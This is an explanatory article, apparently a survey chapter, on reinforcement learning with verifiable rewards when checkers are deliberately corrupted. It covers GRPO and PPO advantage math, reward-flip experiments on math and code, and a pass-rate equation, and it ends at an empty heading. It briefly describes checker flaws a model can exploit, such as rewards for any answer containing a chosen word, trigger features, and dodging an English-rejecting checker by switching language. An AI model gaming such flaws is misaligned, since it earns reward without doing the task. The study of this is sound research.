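# Reinforcement learning on deliberately corrupted verifiable rewards

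## Training on verifiable rewards and the ways a reward can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks that a program can grade. The program, rather than a person or a learned model of people's preferences, marks each attempt as right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key; in coding, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of what happens when these programs make mistakes.

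Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) assumes that the rewards are correct. Since 2025, several research groups have deliberately corrupted them to see what the model learns. They reverse some of the rewards, assign them at random, reward answers for their formatting, check answers against wrong answer keys, or accept any answer that contains a chosen word. The results range from almost no harm to total collapse, and in a few cases a model improved when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. Explaining these differences requires some detail about how a single training step uses a reward.

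### One training step

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four stages. First, the model writes G answers to one question, each sampled at random from its own probability distribution, so that the answers differ. A checker then gives each answer i a reward rᵢ of 0 or 1. Next, the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which are signed weights that set how strongly to reinforce or suppress each answer. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

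The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces the mistakes in a correct answer and makes the sound steps in a wrong answer less likely.

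GRPO is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the value model, which is trained alongside the first and is typically about as large. GRPO avoids training this second network by using the group's mean reward as the baseline. The choice of baseline matters when rewards are unreliable, because an incorrect reward in GRPO immediately shifts the baseline for every other answer in its group, whereas incorrect rewards shift a learned baseline gradually, over many questions.

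From PPO, GRPO keeps the clipped objective. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. For each token the optimiser maximises

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the G answers. Where A is positive, the expression stops growing once ρ passes 1 + ε, so pushing the token further gains nothing. Where A is negative, the gain stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε. On seven simulated robot tasks Schulman and colleagues got their best result with ε = 0.2, a normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no restraint at all. GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model.

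Two variants of GRPO recur in the experiments. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which still subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that division inflates the weight of questions the model solves almost always or almost never. It also drops GRPO's division by answer length, which reduced the penalty per token for long wrong answers. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every group whose rewards are all equal and samples more questions to replace them. It has no KL penalty and gives rewards of +1 and −1. These reward values make no difference after normalisation, because adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

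Clipping takes effect only if the optimiser makes several updates on one batch of answers, because ρ equals 1 at the first update. The *DeepSeekMath* run made one update per batch, and the *DAPO* run made sixteen. Clipping also limits increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 ends at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit because its cap of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. *DAPO* widens the upper range to 0.28 for this reason, and some researchers suspect that the same inequality can make purely random rewards push the model in a consistent direction.

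### A group of eight answers

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two of them are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general formulas, which are √((1 − s)/s) for correct answers and −√(s/(1 − s)) for wrong ones, where s is the pass rate, the probability that the model answers the question correctly. Training therefore reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are rare, and it also suppresses wrong answers more strongly when those are rare.

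Now let the checker make a mistake.

| What the checker does | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the 2 correct answers | Advantage of the 6 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks all eight properly | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| Accepts one wrong answer | 0.375 | 0.48 | +1.29 each | +1.29 for one, −0.77 for five |
| Rejects one correct answer | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each |
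| Reverses all eight marks | 0.75 | 0.43 | −1.73 each | +0.58 each |

If the checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer is reinforced exactly as much as the two correct ones, whose advantage falls by a quarter. If the checker instead rejects one of the correct answers, only the other is reinforced, with an advantage of +2.65, and the rejected one gets the same negative advantage as the wrong answers. Reversing all eight marks flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so the model takes a step as large as it would with correct marks, but in the opposite direction.

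Reward errors also matter in groups that should contribute nothing to training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for 0/1 rewards a group's update equals its standard deviation times a contrast between the rewarded and the unrewarded answers. The update is therefore largest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous. Using the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44% of groups are unanimous at G = 8. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO (+0.88 under Dr. GRPO). DAPO's filter, which uses only the observed rewards, keeps the group. If each mark is flipped independently with probability 0.1, only 43% of all-wrong groups still produce no update, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The rest push the model toward wrong answers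 picked by chance.

### False positives, false negatives and J

Two rates describe a checker's errors. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that get a reward. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that get none. Write r for the true reward and r̃ for the reward the checker actually gives. A wrong answer, with r = 0, has an expected observed reward of FPR. A correct answer, with r = 1, has an expected observed reward of 1 − FNR. One line covers both cases:

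E[r̃ | r] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)·r = FPR + J·r

Youden's index is J = 1 − FPR − FNR, where FPR and FNR are the checker's false positive and false negative rates. It equals 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to correctness, and is negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If both kinds of error occur at the same rate f, J = 1 − 2f, so flipping 40% of the marks gives a J of 0.2.

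For a model with pass rate s, the average observed reward is FPR + J·s. GRPO subtracts this average, which cancels the FPR. On average, a correct answer's reward is J(1 − s) above the mean and a wrong answer's is J·s below it, so the subtraction leaves the clean signal multiplied by J. GRPO then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Rad and colleagues derive an expected gap of J/σ between the advantage of a correct answer and that of a wrong one.

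The formula holds for the group of eight. With proper marks, the gap is 1/0.43 ≈ 2.31. Accepting one of the six wrong answers gives J = 5/6 and a gap of 0.83/0.48 ≈ 1.72. Rejecting one of the two correct answers gives J = 1/2 and a gap of 0.50/0.33 ≈ 1.51. In both cases, correct answers still score higher on average, but by less. If the process works this way, the sign of J should determine whether training helps or harms. Experiments that flip the marks of single answers test this prediction.

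The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors random and all others systematic. A systematic error depends on the question or on features of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. The checker's FPR and FNR are then averages over the model's current answers, so they drift as the model changes. A checker with a high J early in training may have a very low one later, even if the checker itself stays the same.

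### Why researchers inject errors

Real checkers err often enough for the question to matter in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These rates give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

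Training a model with such a checker doesn't show how often the checker errs or how well the model would have done with correct rewards. Counting the errors during training requires a better checker, and anyone who had one would have little reason to use the worse one. Without a run on correct rewards for comparison, a model's poor performance might be due to the checker, the questions or the optimiser.

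Injecting errors deliberately solves both problems. Egashira and colleagues train models to add decimal numbers, a task with answers that are trivial to check exactly, and then add chosen errors to the exact checker. At every step they record the reward the model receives, the reward it would have received without the errors, and the checker's current false positive and false negative rates. They compare the results with a run on the same task without injected errors.

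Many other experiments add errors to a checker that already makes some. If the verdicts of a checker with index J₀ are flipped at rate f, and both kinds of error are random, the combined index is (1 − 2f)·J₀. With the rule-based checker above, a nominal flip rate of 20% gives a J of 0.54 rather than 0.60. Even the run without added flips includes the checker's own errors. Correcting for these errors makes a small difference for mathematics, and probably a larger one for code, where tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

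The more serious worry is that the injected errors may not resemble real ones. Earlier studies mostly used random errors, which are easy to inject and analyse. Egashira and colleagues object that practical checkers tend to fail in patterns, so reassuring results with random errors may be weak evidence about training with such checkers. They therefore injected patterned errors as well.

### Kinds of corruption

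The corruptions that researchers have tried differ in whether the error depends on anything about the answer besides its correctness, whether all the answers in a group share it, and whether it is redrawn at random each time or is permanent.

| Corruption | Depends on the answer's content? | Shared by the group? | Redrawn or permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-level flip: one draw reverses all the marks of a question | No | Yes | Redrawn at each visit, or permanent if the experimenter picks the questions once |
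| Answer-level flip: each mark has its own draw | No | No | Redrawn |
| Random reward: a coin toss replaces the check | No, not even on correctness | No | Redrawn |
| Proxy reward: format, a stock phrase or agreement with the majority replaces correctness | Yes | No, though whole groups may come to satisfy it | Permanent rule |
| Wrong label: an honest check against an incorrect key | Yes | Yes, the group shares the key | Permanent |
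| Trigger: a correct check that also accepts any answer with a certain feature | Yes | No | Permanent rule |

A model can learn to exploit or avoid a reward error only if the error depends on the content of its answer. Wording has no effect on random errors, but if answers containing the word "python" always pass, a model can learn to include it. One of the checkers that Egashira and colleagues built rejects correct answers written in English, and a model can avoid this by switching to another language. A proxy reward and a trigger both give reward for a feature of the text, but a trigger leaves the ordinary reward for correct answers in place, so the model has two ways to earn reward.

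A question-level flip applies to every answer in a group. At rate f, it leaves the group's advantages intact with probability 1 − f and negates them with probability f, so the average is exactly (1 − 2f) times the clean advantage. If all the answers had the same reward before the flip, they still do afterward, and their advantages stay at zero. Answer-level flips instead mix correct and incorrect rewards within a group, and they can give these unanimous groups a false training signal. At f = 0.5, J is zero under both designs, but answer-level flipping makes the reward random, while question-level flipping still separates right answers from wrong ones in every group, with the order reversed in half of them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) injected both kinds of flip, which allows a comparison within one study.

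Real checkers seem to fall between these designs. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured how strongly a checker's failures cluster among eight answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi report that Xin found an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means they always occur together. Some of that clustering may come from the questions themselves, since all kinds of failure are more likely on hard questions.

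When a question comes up more than once in training, errors that are redrawn at random on each visit partly cancel, whereas a permanent error pushes the same way each time. A wrong label is the clearest example of a permanent error. Every correct answer to the affected question gets 0, so the FNR is 1 and J equals −FPR, where the FPR is the chance that a wrong answer matches the bad key. If the key is an arbitrary number, hardly any answer matches it, so nearly always the whole group gets 0 and the question provides no training signal. If the key is a mistake the model often makes, training rewards that mistake on every visit.

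## Flipping all the rewards of a question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained language models on mathematics while reversing all the rewards for up to half of the questions. With 40% of the questions flipped, their main model came within four points of its score with correct rewards. Tolerance was similar in later experiments on code, where models lost about two points with 30% flipped. These experiments also suggest that the tolerance depends on flipping whole questions, because errors that affect single answers at the same rate seem to lower scores more.

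### The experiment on mathematics

Lv and colleagues used PPO without a KL penalty to train Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 questions. The model wrote four answers to each question, and a program compared each final answer with the key. For each question, the researchers then reversed all four rewards with probability f, which they varied from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points.

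On MATH-500, accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Lower flip rates gave about the same final score as correct rewards. At 50%, training failed. Lv and colleagues call this a collapse, while Gupta and Joshi read it as a failure to learn, which J = 0 predicts.

Scores on two harder tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), followed the same pattern but fluctuated more. On these tests, the run with 20% flips peaked higher than the clean run, probably by chance.

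Each of these figures is the highest point on its curve, as measured on the test questions themselves. Picking the highest point inflates the score of a run that fluctuates, so the true gap on MATH-500 may be somewhat larger than 3.8 points. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars.

The result didn't carry over to every model. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model of the same family, also tolerated 40% flips and ended close to its score with correct rewards, but it took noticeably longer to get there. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored well below the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to 0 at a flip rate of 30%. Lv and colleagues conclude that the tolerance holds mainly for models that already reason well before this training.

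### Why the average update keeps its direction

Under GRPO, a flip reverses the sign of each of a question's advantages, so at flip rate f the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the clean one. In the group of eight with two correct answers, a flip rate of 40% shrinks the average advantage from +1.73 to +0.35 for correct answers and from −0.58 to −0.12 for incorrect ones. Training still favours the correct answers, but only a fifth as strongly.

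Lv and colleagues used PPO, where flipping the rewards doesn't exactly reverse the advantages. In their version, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that token. If v is the chance, given the text so far, that the answer will be correct, a value model that has adapted to the flips predicts a reward of f + (1 − 2f)·v. The expected advantage for an answer with true reward r is then (1 − 2f)·(r − v), so flips shrink the average advantage by the same factor as in GRPO.

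The noise around that average is worse in PPO, though. If all four answers to a question are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero whether or not the rewards are flipped, but PPO generally gives them nonzero advantages. At f = 0.3, a well-adapted value model predicts a reward of 0.3 for a question the policy never answers correctly. The four wrong answers then get −0.3 each when the rewards are correct and +0.7 each when they are flipped. These advantages cancel out over many questions, but each one still moves the policy in an arbitrary direction.

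This might help explain Llama's failure. Gupta and Joshi point out that flipping 30% of the rewards leaves 40% of the signal, which should only slow learning. But a model that rarely solves a problem has no chance on most questions, and under PPO those questions add only noise. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weak reasoning in general. They didn't try GRPO, under which those questions would have had no effect.

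They also explain the success of the Qwen models differently. They argue that many wrong answers contain sound reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. If the reasoning were worthless, they say, flipping the rewards should at least have slowed training. As evidence, they report that rewarding stock phrases, without checking the answer, worked almost as well for a while.

Wrong answers may contain sound reasoning, but this isn't needed to explain the flip experiment. At any flip rate below 50%, correct answers still receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average, which is enough to push training in the right direction. Flipping also penalises correct answers, and sound reasoning in the wrong answers does nothing to offset that penalty.

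### Why training did not slow fivefold

At 40% flips, only a fifth of the signal is left, so one might expect training to take five times as long. Lv and colleagues plot 150 steps, the first 20 of which train only the value model, and describe the convergence at 40% as rapid, but they give no figure for the speed. Their statement that speed stays similar covers only the lower flip rates, where the expected slowdown is smaller (a factor of 1.25 at 10% flips and 1.67 at 20%). The 3B model did slow down, so the evidence for an unexpectedly small slowdown comes mostly from one run of one model.

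The optimiser probably explains part of this. Most language model training uses Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Flips leave each question's gradient at full size but make some point the wrong way. If they instead shrank every gradient to a fifth, Adam would scale the gradients back up and training wouldn't slow at all. How much the reversed gradients slow training depends on how closely the questions' gradients align without flips.

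If all 128 questions in a batch would push a parameter in the same direction with equal force without flips, then flipping 40% of them leaves about 77 pushing the right way and 51 the wrong way. The net push is then 0.2 times the clean one on average. It is fairly steady across batches, with a root-mean-square size of √(0.2² + 0.96/128) ≈ 0.218 times the clean push. Adam divides the average push by this size, so the average step is 0.2/0.218 ≈ 92% of the clean step.

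If the gradients from different questions point in mostly unrelated directions, they largely cancel even without flips, so the flips barely change the typical size of the batch's gradient. Adam therefore doesn't scale up the step to compensate, and the useful part of each step falls to a fifth of its size without flips.

Early training may be closer to the first case. The starting score of 5% is so low that the model was probably failing to present its answers in the required form, and it could learn that form from nearly every question.

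*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the study that repeated these flips on code, includes a similar caution. Because Adam transforms gradients nonlinearly, a smaller expected gradient doesn't imply a proportionally smaller update. The paper also works out the effect of clipping, which goes the other way. Once a token's probability ratio has left the clip range, a correct reward no longer pushes it further out, but a flipped one still pulls it back. If A is a token's clean advantage, ℓ is its clean clipped objective and D is how far the ratio lies outside the range, the expected objective under flips is

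(1 − 2f)·ℓ − f·|A|·D

The extra term holds the model back, so clipping can't explain why training stayed fast.

The result of the mathematics experiment is also stronger than it looks. If each batch held 128 questions, 150 steps used at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, and the model never saw the same problem twice. The errors on any single question therefore could not average out. Correct and reversed rewards had to cancel across different questions, which works only if what the model learns from one problem carries over to others.

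### The same flips on code

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye ran their version with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. They trained on 374 problems and validated on 90. The reward was the share of tests an answer passed, and a flip swapped passes and fails for all 16 answers to a problem. Each run went through the training problems about 33 times in 260 steps, with new flips each time.

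The first version of the paper appeared in April 2026. The revised text of September 2026 is more cautious and adds more runs, each with a different random seed. It gives these results for Qwen3 8B, with differences in percentage points and 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Flip rate | Runs | Best score | Best score, difference from clean | Late training, difference from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
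| 0 | 4 | 0.900 | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.888 | −1.2 (−5.9 to +3.5) | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.894 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 0.892 | −0.8 (−2.6 to +1.0) | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.896 | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.884 | −1.7 (−3.2 to −0.1) | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.880 | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
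| 40% | 4 | 0.817 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.599 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The last column averages the scores at steps 239 and 259 to avoid picking each run's best checkpoint. By that measure, flips of up to 20% lower the score by less than one point on average, while flips of 30% lower it by two points and flips of 40% by more than eight. But the intervals are wide enough that the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. They also cover only the variation between training runs, since every run was tested on the same 90 validation problems. Plesner and colleagues now say that the data don't show the loss to be under one point.

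Training with 40% flips kept most of the benefit of clean training. Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training, so clean training added 41 points and training with 40% flips added 33. Much of the loss seems to be in reliability. On the stricter measure of passing all three tests, the best success rate for a single attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4% in both cases, though these figures come from only two runs each.

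At 50% flips, results varied widely between runs. The late-training average was 0.355, below the untrained model's score, with a standard deviation of 0.339, so at least one run ended with a score near zero. The updates average to zero at this flip rate, but each batch still changes the model. Because these changes have no consistent direction, they can add up to make the model worse.

There is less evidence for the other models. Zhipu's GLM4 9B reached 0.900 with 10% flips and 0.905 without, over three runs each. Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 without flips. With flips, its peaks ranged from 0.643 to 0.678 with no clear trend across flip rates, each of which was run once. Its final scores fell well below its peaks with or without flips. The code experiments therefore don't reproduce the collapse of Llama that Lv and colleagues saw, but the task, the algorithm and the number of answers per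 question all differed.

Plesner and colleagues also tried scientific questions from GPQA, with a variant of GRPO. Qwen3 8B went from 0.540 to 0.600 with correct rewards and to 0.603 with 30% flips. Since clean training gained only six points on 198 questions, this is weak evidence that training tolerates the flips.

The paper's main text suggests that a little noise might help by keeping the model from overfitting its training problems, but the final scores show no such advantage. Qwen3 8B scored 0.880 at 10% flips and 0.884 with correct rewards, the latter from four runs. The correct-reward score was 0.864 when it was based on only two runs, which made the noise seem helpful. The main text also offers a toy example in which random noise helps a simple optimiser escape poor solutions on a bumpy surface, but the revised appendices state that this example used a different kind of noise and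 has no bearing on overfitting. According to the appendices, the preserved average direction is enough to explain why the models could learn.

When a question's rewards are flipped permanently, the errors can't cancel over repeated visits to it, as they do with temporary flips. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports a test that reversed the rewards of a random subset of hard questions during training. Qwen3-4B-Base scored lower with both GRPO and the paper's own variant of it. GRPO gives rare correct answers the largest advantages, so reversing the rewards suppresses correct answers most strongly on hard questions.

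### Drawing the two kinds of error separately

In another set of runs, Plesner and colleagues replaced the single draw per question with two. One decided whether all passed tests counted as failed, and the other whether all failed tests counted as passed. If both changes happened, the rewards were reversed as before. If only one happened, every answer got the same reward and the question had no effect on training.

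When each draw has a probability of 50%, the average signal is zero, just as with full reversals at 50%. But half of the questions drop out instead of adding noise. The best score was 0.781 (from a single seed), compared with 0.599 for full reversals. Both designs have the same false positive and false negative rates, so those rates alone don't determine how much damage the errors do.

An answer without any code gets a penalty of −0.25, and the flips don't change this. The model can therefore learn to write code in the expected place even when the test results carry no information. Because the penalty stays the same, a flip also isn't an exact reversal in groups where some answers lack code.

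These runs can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. A question's signal stays intact only if neither error happens and reverses only if both do, so swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of updates unchanged.

### Four ways to spread a 10% error rate

Since each of the 16 answers to a problem runs against three tests, the results form a grid of 16 rows and 3 columns. Plesner and colleagues flipped this grid in four ways. They reversed the whole grid, one column (a test that is wrong for every answer), one row (an answer with all its results reversed) or a single cell. In each case the chance of an error was 10%. The best scores were:

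| Unit that flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.901 (2 runs) | 0.905 (3 runs) |
| All results for a question | 0.886 (3 runs) | 0.900 (3 runs) |
| One test, for all answers | 0.893 (2 runs) | 0.891 (1 run) |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.864 (2 runs) | 0.866 (1 run) |
| One test, for one answer | 0.854 (2 runs) | 0.875 (1 run) |

Plesner and colleagues conclude that the type of noise doesn't matter. Gupta and Joshi conclude nearly the opposite from the same numbers, because flipping the rewards of single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Gupta and Joshi's reading seems better supported, since both models did worse with either kind of single-answer flip than with either kind of flip shared by all the answers to a question.

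The evidence is still limited. With three more runs, whole-question flips reach 0.891 on Qwen3 8B by step 259, 2.7 points above answer-level flips. There are only two answer-level runs, so a 95% interval for this gap runs from about −1 to +6 points.

There is a reason to expect such a gap. For 0/1 rewards, both kinds of flip shrink the average difference between correct and wrong answers by the same factor, 1 − 2f, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They differ in how much noise they add. Suppose a share s of the G answers in a group is correct. The total variance that flips add to the rewards, after subtracting the group mean, is

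- 4f(1 − f)·G·s(1 − s) for question-level flips
- f(1 − f)·(G − 1) for answer-level flips

Question-level and answer-level flips add almost the same amount of noise when half of the answers are correct. When nearly all the answers agree, question-level noise is much smaller, while answer-level noise stays the same. With 15 of 16 answers correct and 10% flips, question-level noise is 0.34 and answer-level noise is 1.35. As a model improves, nearly all the answers are correct in more groups, so answer-level flips should do the most harm late in training, when the model would otherwise reach its best score.

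Lv and colleagues expected the reverse. They chose question-level flips because they thought flipping the rewards of individual answers "does not effectively introduce noise". They argue that if a model writes several correct answers and only some earn a reward, rewards become sparser, which slows training but hardly changes the final result. They ran no experiment to check this. They also don't account for wrong answers that gain a reward, including those in groups where every answer is wrong.

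The code results don't settle whether the harm is only a delay. The two answer-level runs of Qwen3 8B scored highest at steps 239 and 259, so they might have caught up with more training. The GLM4 9B run peaked at step 59 and then declined to 0.835, which a delay can't explain. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that the harm is only a delay. It proves that when GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, flips lower the accuracy at which training settles, although the model still ends up better than it began.

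Xin's *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* estimates that a real checker's errors cluster within a question, so that its errors on eight answers carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The clustering is strong for answers with square roots or symbolic expressions and weak for stray spaces at the end of an answer. Even so, a real checker is unlikely to reverse a question's rewards, because it would have to accept all the wrong answers as well as reject all the correct ones. A checker that can't parse square roots, for example, rejects both, and the question drops out of training.

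## Flipping the rewards of single answers

If each answer's reward flips independently, the average update still favours correct answers as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues built a theory on this fact and concluded that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, which they call "rate, not fate". Experiments support the theory's threshold, since training stops helping when J reaches zero. The claim about the endpoint is more doubtful, because models trained on noisy rewards usually finish below models trained on correct ones. It's unclear whether more training would close the gap.

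### An equation for the pass rate

The theory treats each question as a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each arm is a recurring way of answering the question, and training shifts probability between the arms. In the simplest case there are two arms, and the model picks the correct one with probability s and the wrong one with probability 1 − s.

Let L be the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(s/(1 − s)), and η the learning rate. Sampling the correct arm with advantage A moves L by ηA(1 − s), and sampling the wrong arm with advantage A moves it by −ηA·s. Weighting these two changes by how often the model samples each arm gives an average change in L of

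η · s(1 − s) · (average advantage of a correct answer − average advantage of a wrong one)

The difference in brackets is the gap J/σ from the first section. A small change in L changes s by s(1 − s) times as much, so the pass rate follows

ds/dt = η · (J/σ) · s²(1 − s)²

Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), and q = FPR + J·s is the average observed reward. Rad and colleagues write the equation for the probability of a wrong answer, which changes at the same speed as s but in the opposite direction.

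Everything on the right except J is positive when s is between 0 and 1, so the pass rate rises toward 1 if J is positive and falls toward 0 if J is negative. If J = 0, it only drifts randomly. A question with s = 0 stays there whatever the value of J, because the model never produces a correct answer to reinforce. The pass rate changes slowly near both ends. With correct rewards, for example, a pass rate of 5% rises only a twelfth as fast as one of 50%.

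Real questions have several correct and several wrong ways of answering, or arms. In the general version of the equation, this affects the speed of change but not its direction. When J is positive, the correct arm with the highest probability gradually displaces the other correct ones, while the wrong arms become less likely and closer to each other in probability.

The derivation replaces each group's mean and standard deviation with their expected values and treats every question separately. It also assumes steps small enough that ratio clipping doesn't change their average direction.

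### How much noise slows training

Rad and colleagues measure time on a clock that runs at rate η|J|/σ. They show that on this clock, all runs with a positive J follow the same path from a given starting point, so J affects only how fast they follow it.

The slowdown isn't a constant 1/J, however, because σ also depends on the noise and on the pass rate. Solving the equation for equal false positive and false negative rates gives these training times, as multiples of the time needed with correct rewards:

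| Flip rate | 1/J | From 50% to 90% correct | From 90% to 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.6 |

Flips slow training most in its late stages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, σ. With correct rewards, σ shrinks as the model improves, which magnifies the penalty for its few remaining mistakes. Flips keep σ from falling below √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.3 at a 10% flip rate, so most of that magnification disappears. In the long run, the error rate falls as 1/t² if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so flips slow it by a factor of 1/J throughout training.

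The claim about endpoints is hard to test because a run that takes 7.6 times as long to finish will look much like a run with a lower ceiling if both stop at the same step.

### The threshold at J = 0

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the researchers flipped the verdict on each one independently at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times without a KL penalty, and each run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes over the problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

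| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory. Runs with J = 0.3 also improved, by an amount that depended on which kind of error was more common.

The runs are too short to show whether training with some rewards flipped eventually reaches the same performance as training with correct rewards. At J = 0.7, the model made 73% of the gain it made with correct rewards. Slower learning would produce about this result, but a lower limit on final performance could also produce it.

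A second experiment gives better evidence about final scores. Rad and colleagues trained DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat with PPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model started at roughly 24%. The runs with positive J all reached about 63–64% after two passes, while runs with J near zero ended at 21–22% and runs with negative J ended at 1–3%. So on this task, noise had little effect on the final score as long as J was positive.

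The collapse on the Python problems at J = −0.1 is much larger than the equation predicts. At any given pass rate, s should fall at most about a tenth as fast as it rises with correct rewards. Correct rewards added 8 points, so the loss should have been around one point, but it was 12.6 points.

Rad and colleagues suggest one reason. A failing model may write longer answers, and their software gives no reward to answers over the length limit. This adds false negatives, which lower J further. Another possible reason is that all the questions share one set of parameters. If the model learns to write broken code for one problem, it may do so for others too, and an equation for a single question doesn't include this effect.

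### Why a KL penalty lowers the endpoint

A KL penalty removes the sharp threshold at J = 0. It pulls the pass rate back toward its starting value s₀, and training settles where this pull balances the effect of the rewards. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the final pass rate is above s₀ if J is positive, equal to s₀ if J is zero and below s₀ if J is negative. A misleading checker therefore still makes the model worse, but the penalty prevents total collapse. The penalty also makes the final pass rate depend on the amount of noise, even when J is positive.

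Mroueh derived the resting point for correct rewards, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* extended the result to flipped ones. If β is the strength of the penalty, the resting pass rate s* satisfies

ln(s*/(1 − s*)) = ln(s₀/(1 − s₀)) + J/(βσ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards at s*. Flips always make J/σ smaller, so they lower the resting point.

But the drop may be tiny. At β = 0.01, a common setting, even a J of 0.1 adds at least 20 to the log-odds, since σ is at most 0.5. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least 485 million, so a question that starts at a pass rate of 1% would end above 99.99%.

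Rad and colleagues' equation gives a larger drop because the effect of the rewards fades faster than the penalty as the pass rate nears 0% or 100%. For a question with one correct and one wrong arm, a pass rate that starts at 50% settles at about 99.9% with correct rewards and 93% at J = 0.1. Both results assume that the model can adjust its answers to each question freely, and neither concerns accuracy on new questions.

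### Losses after a fixed amount of training

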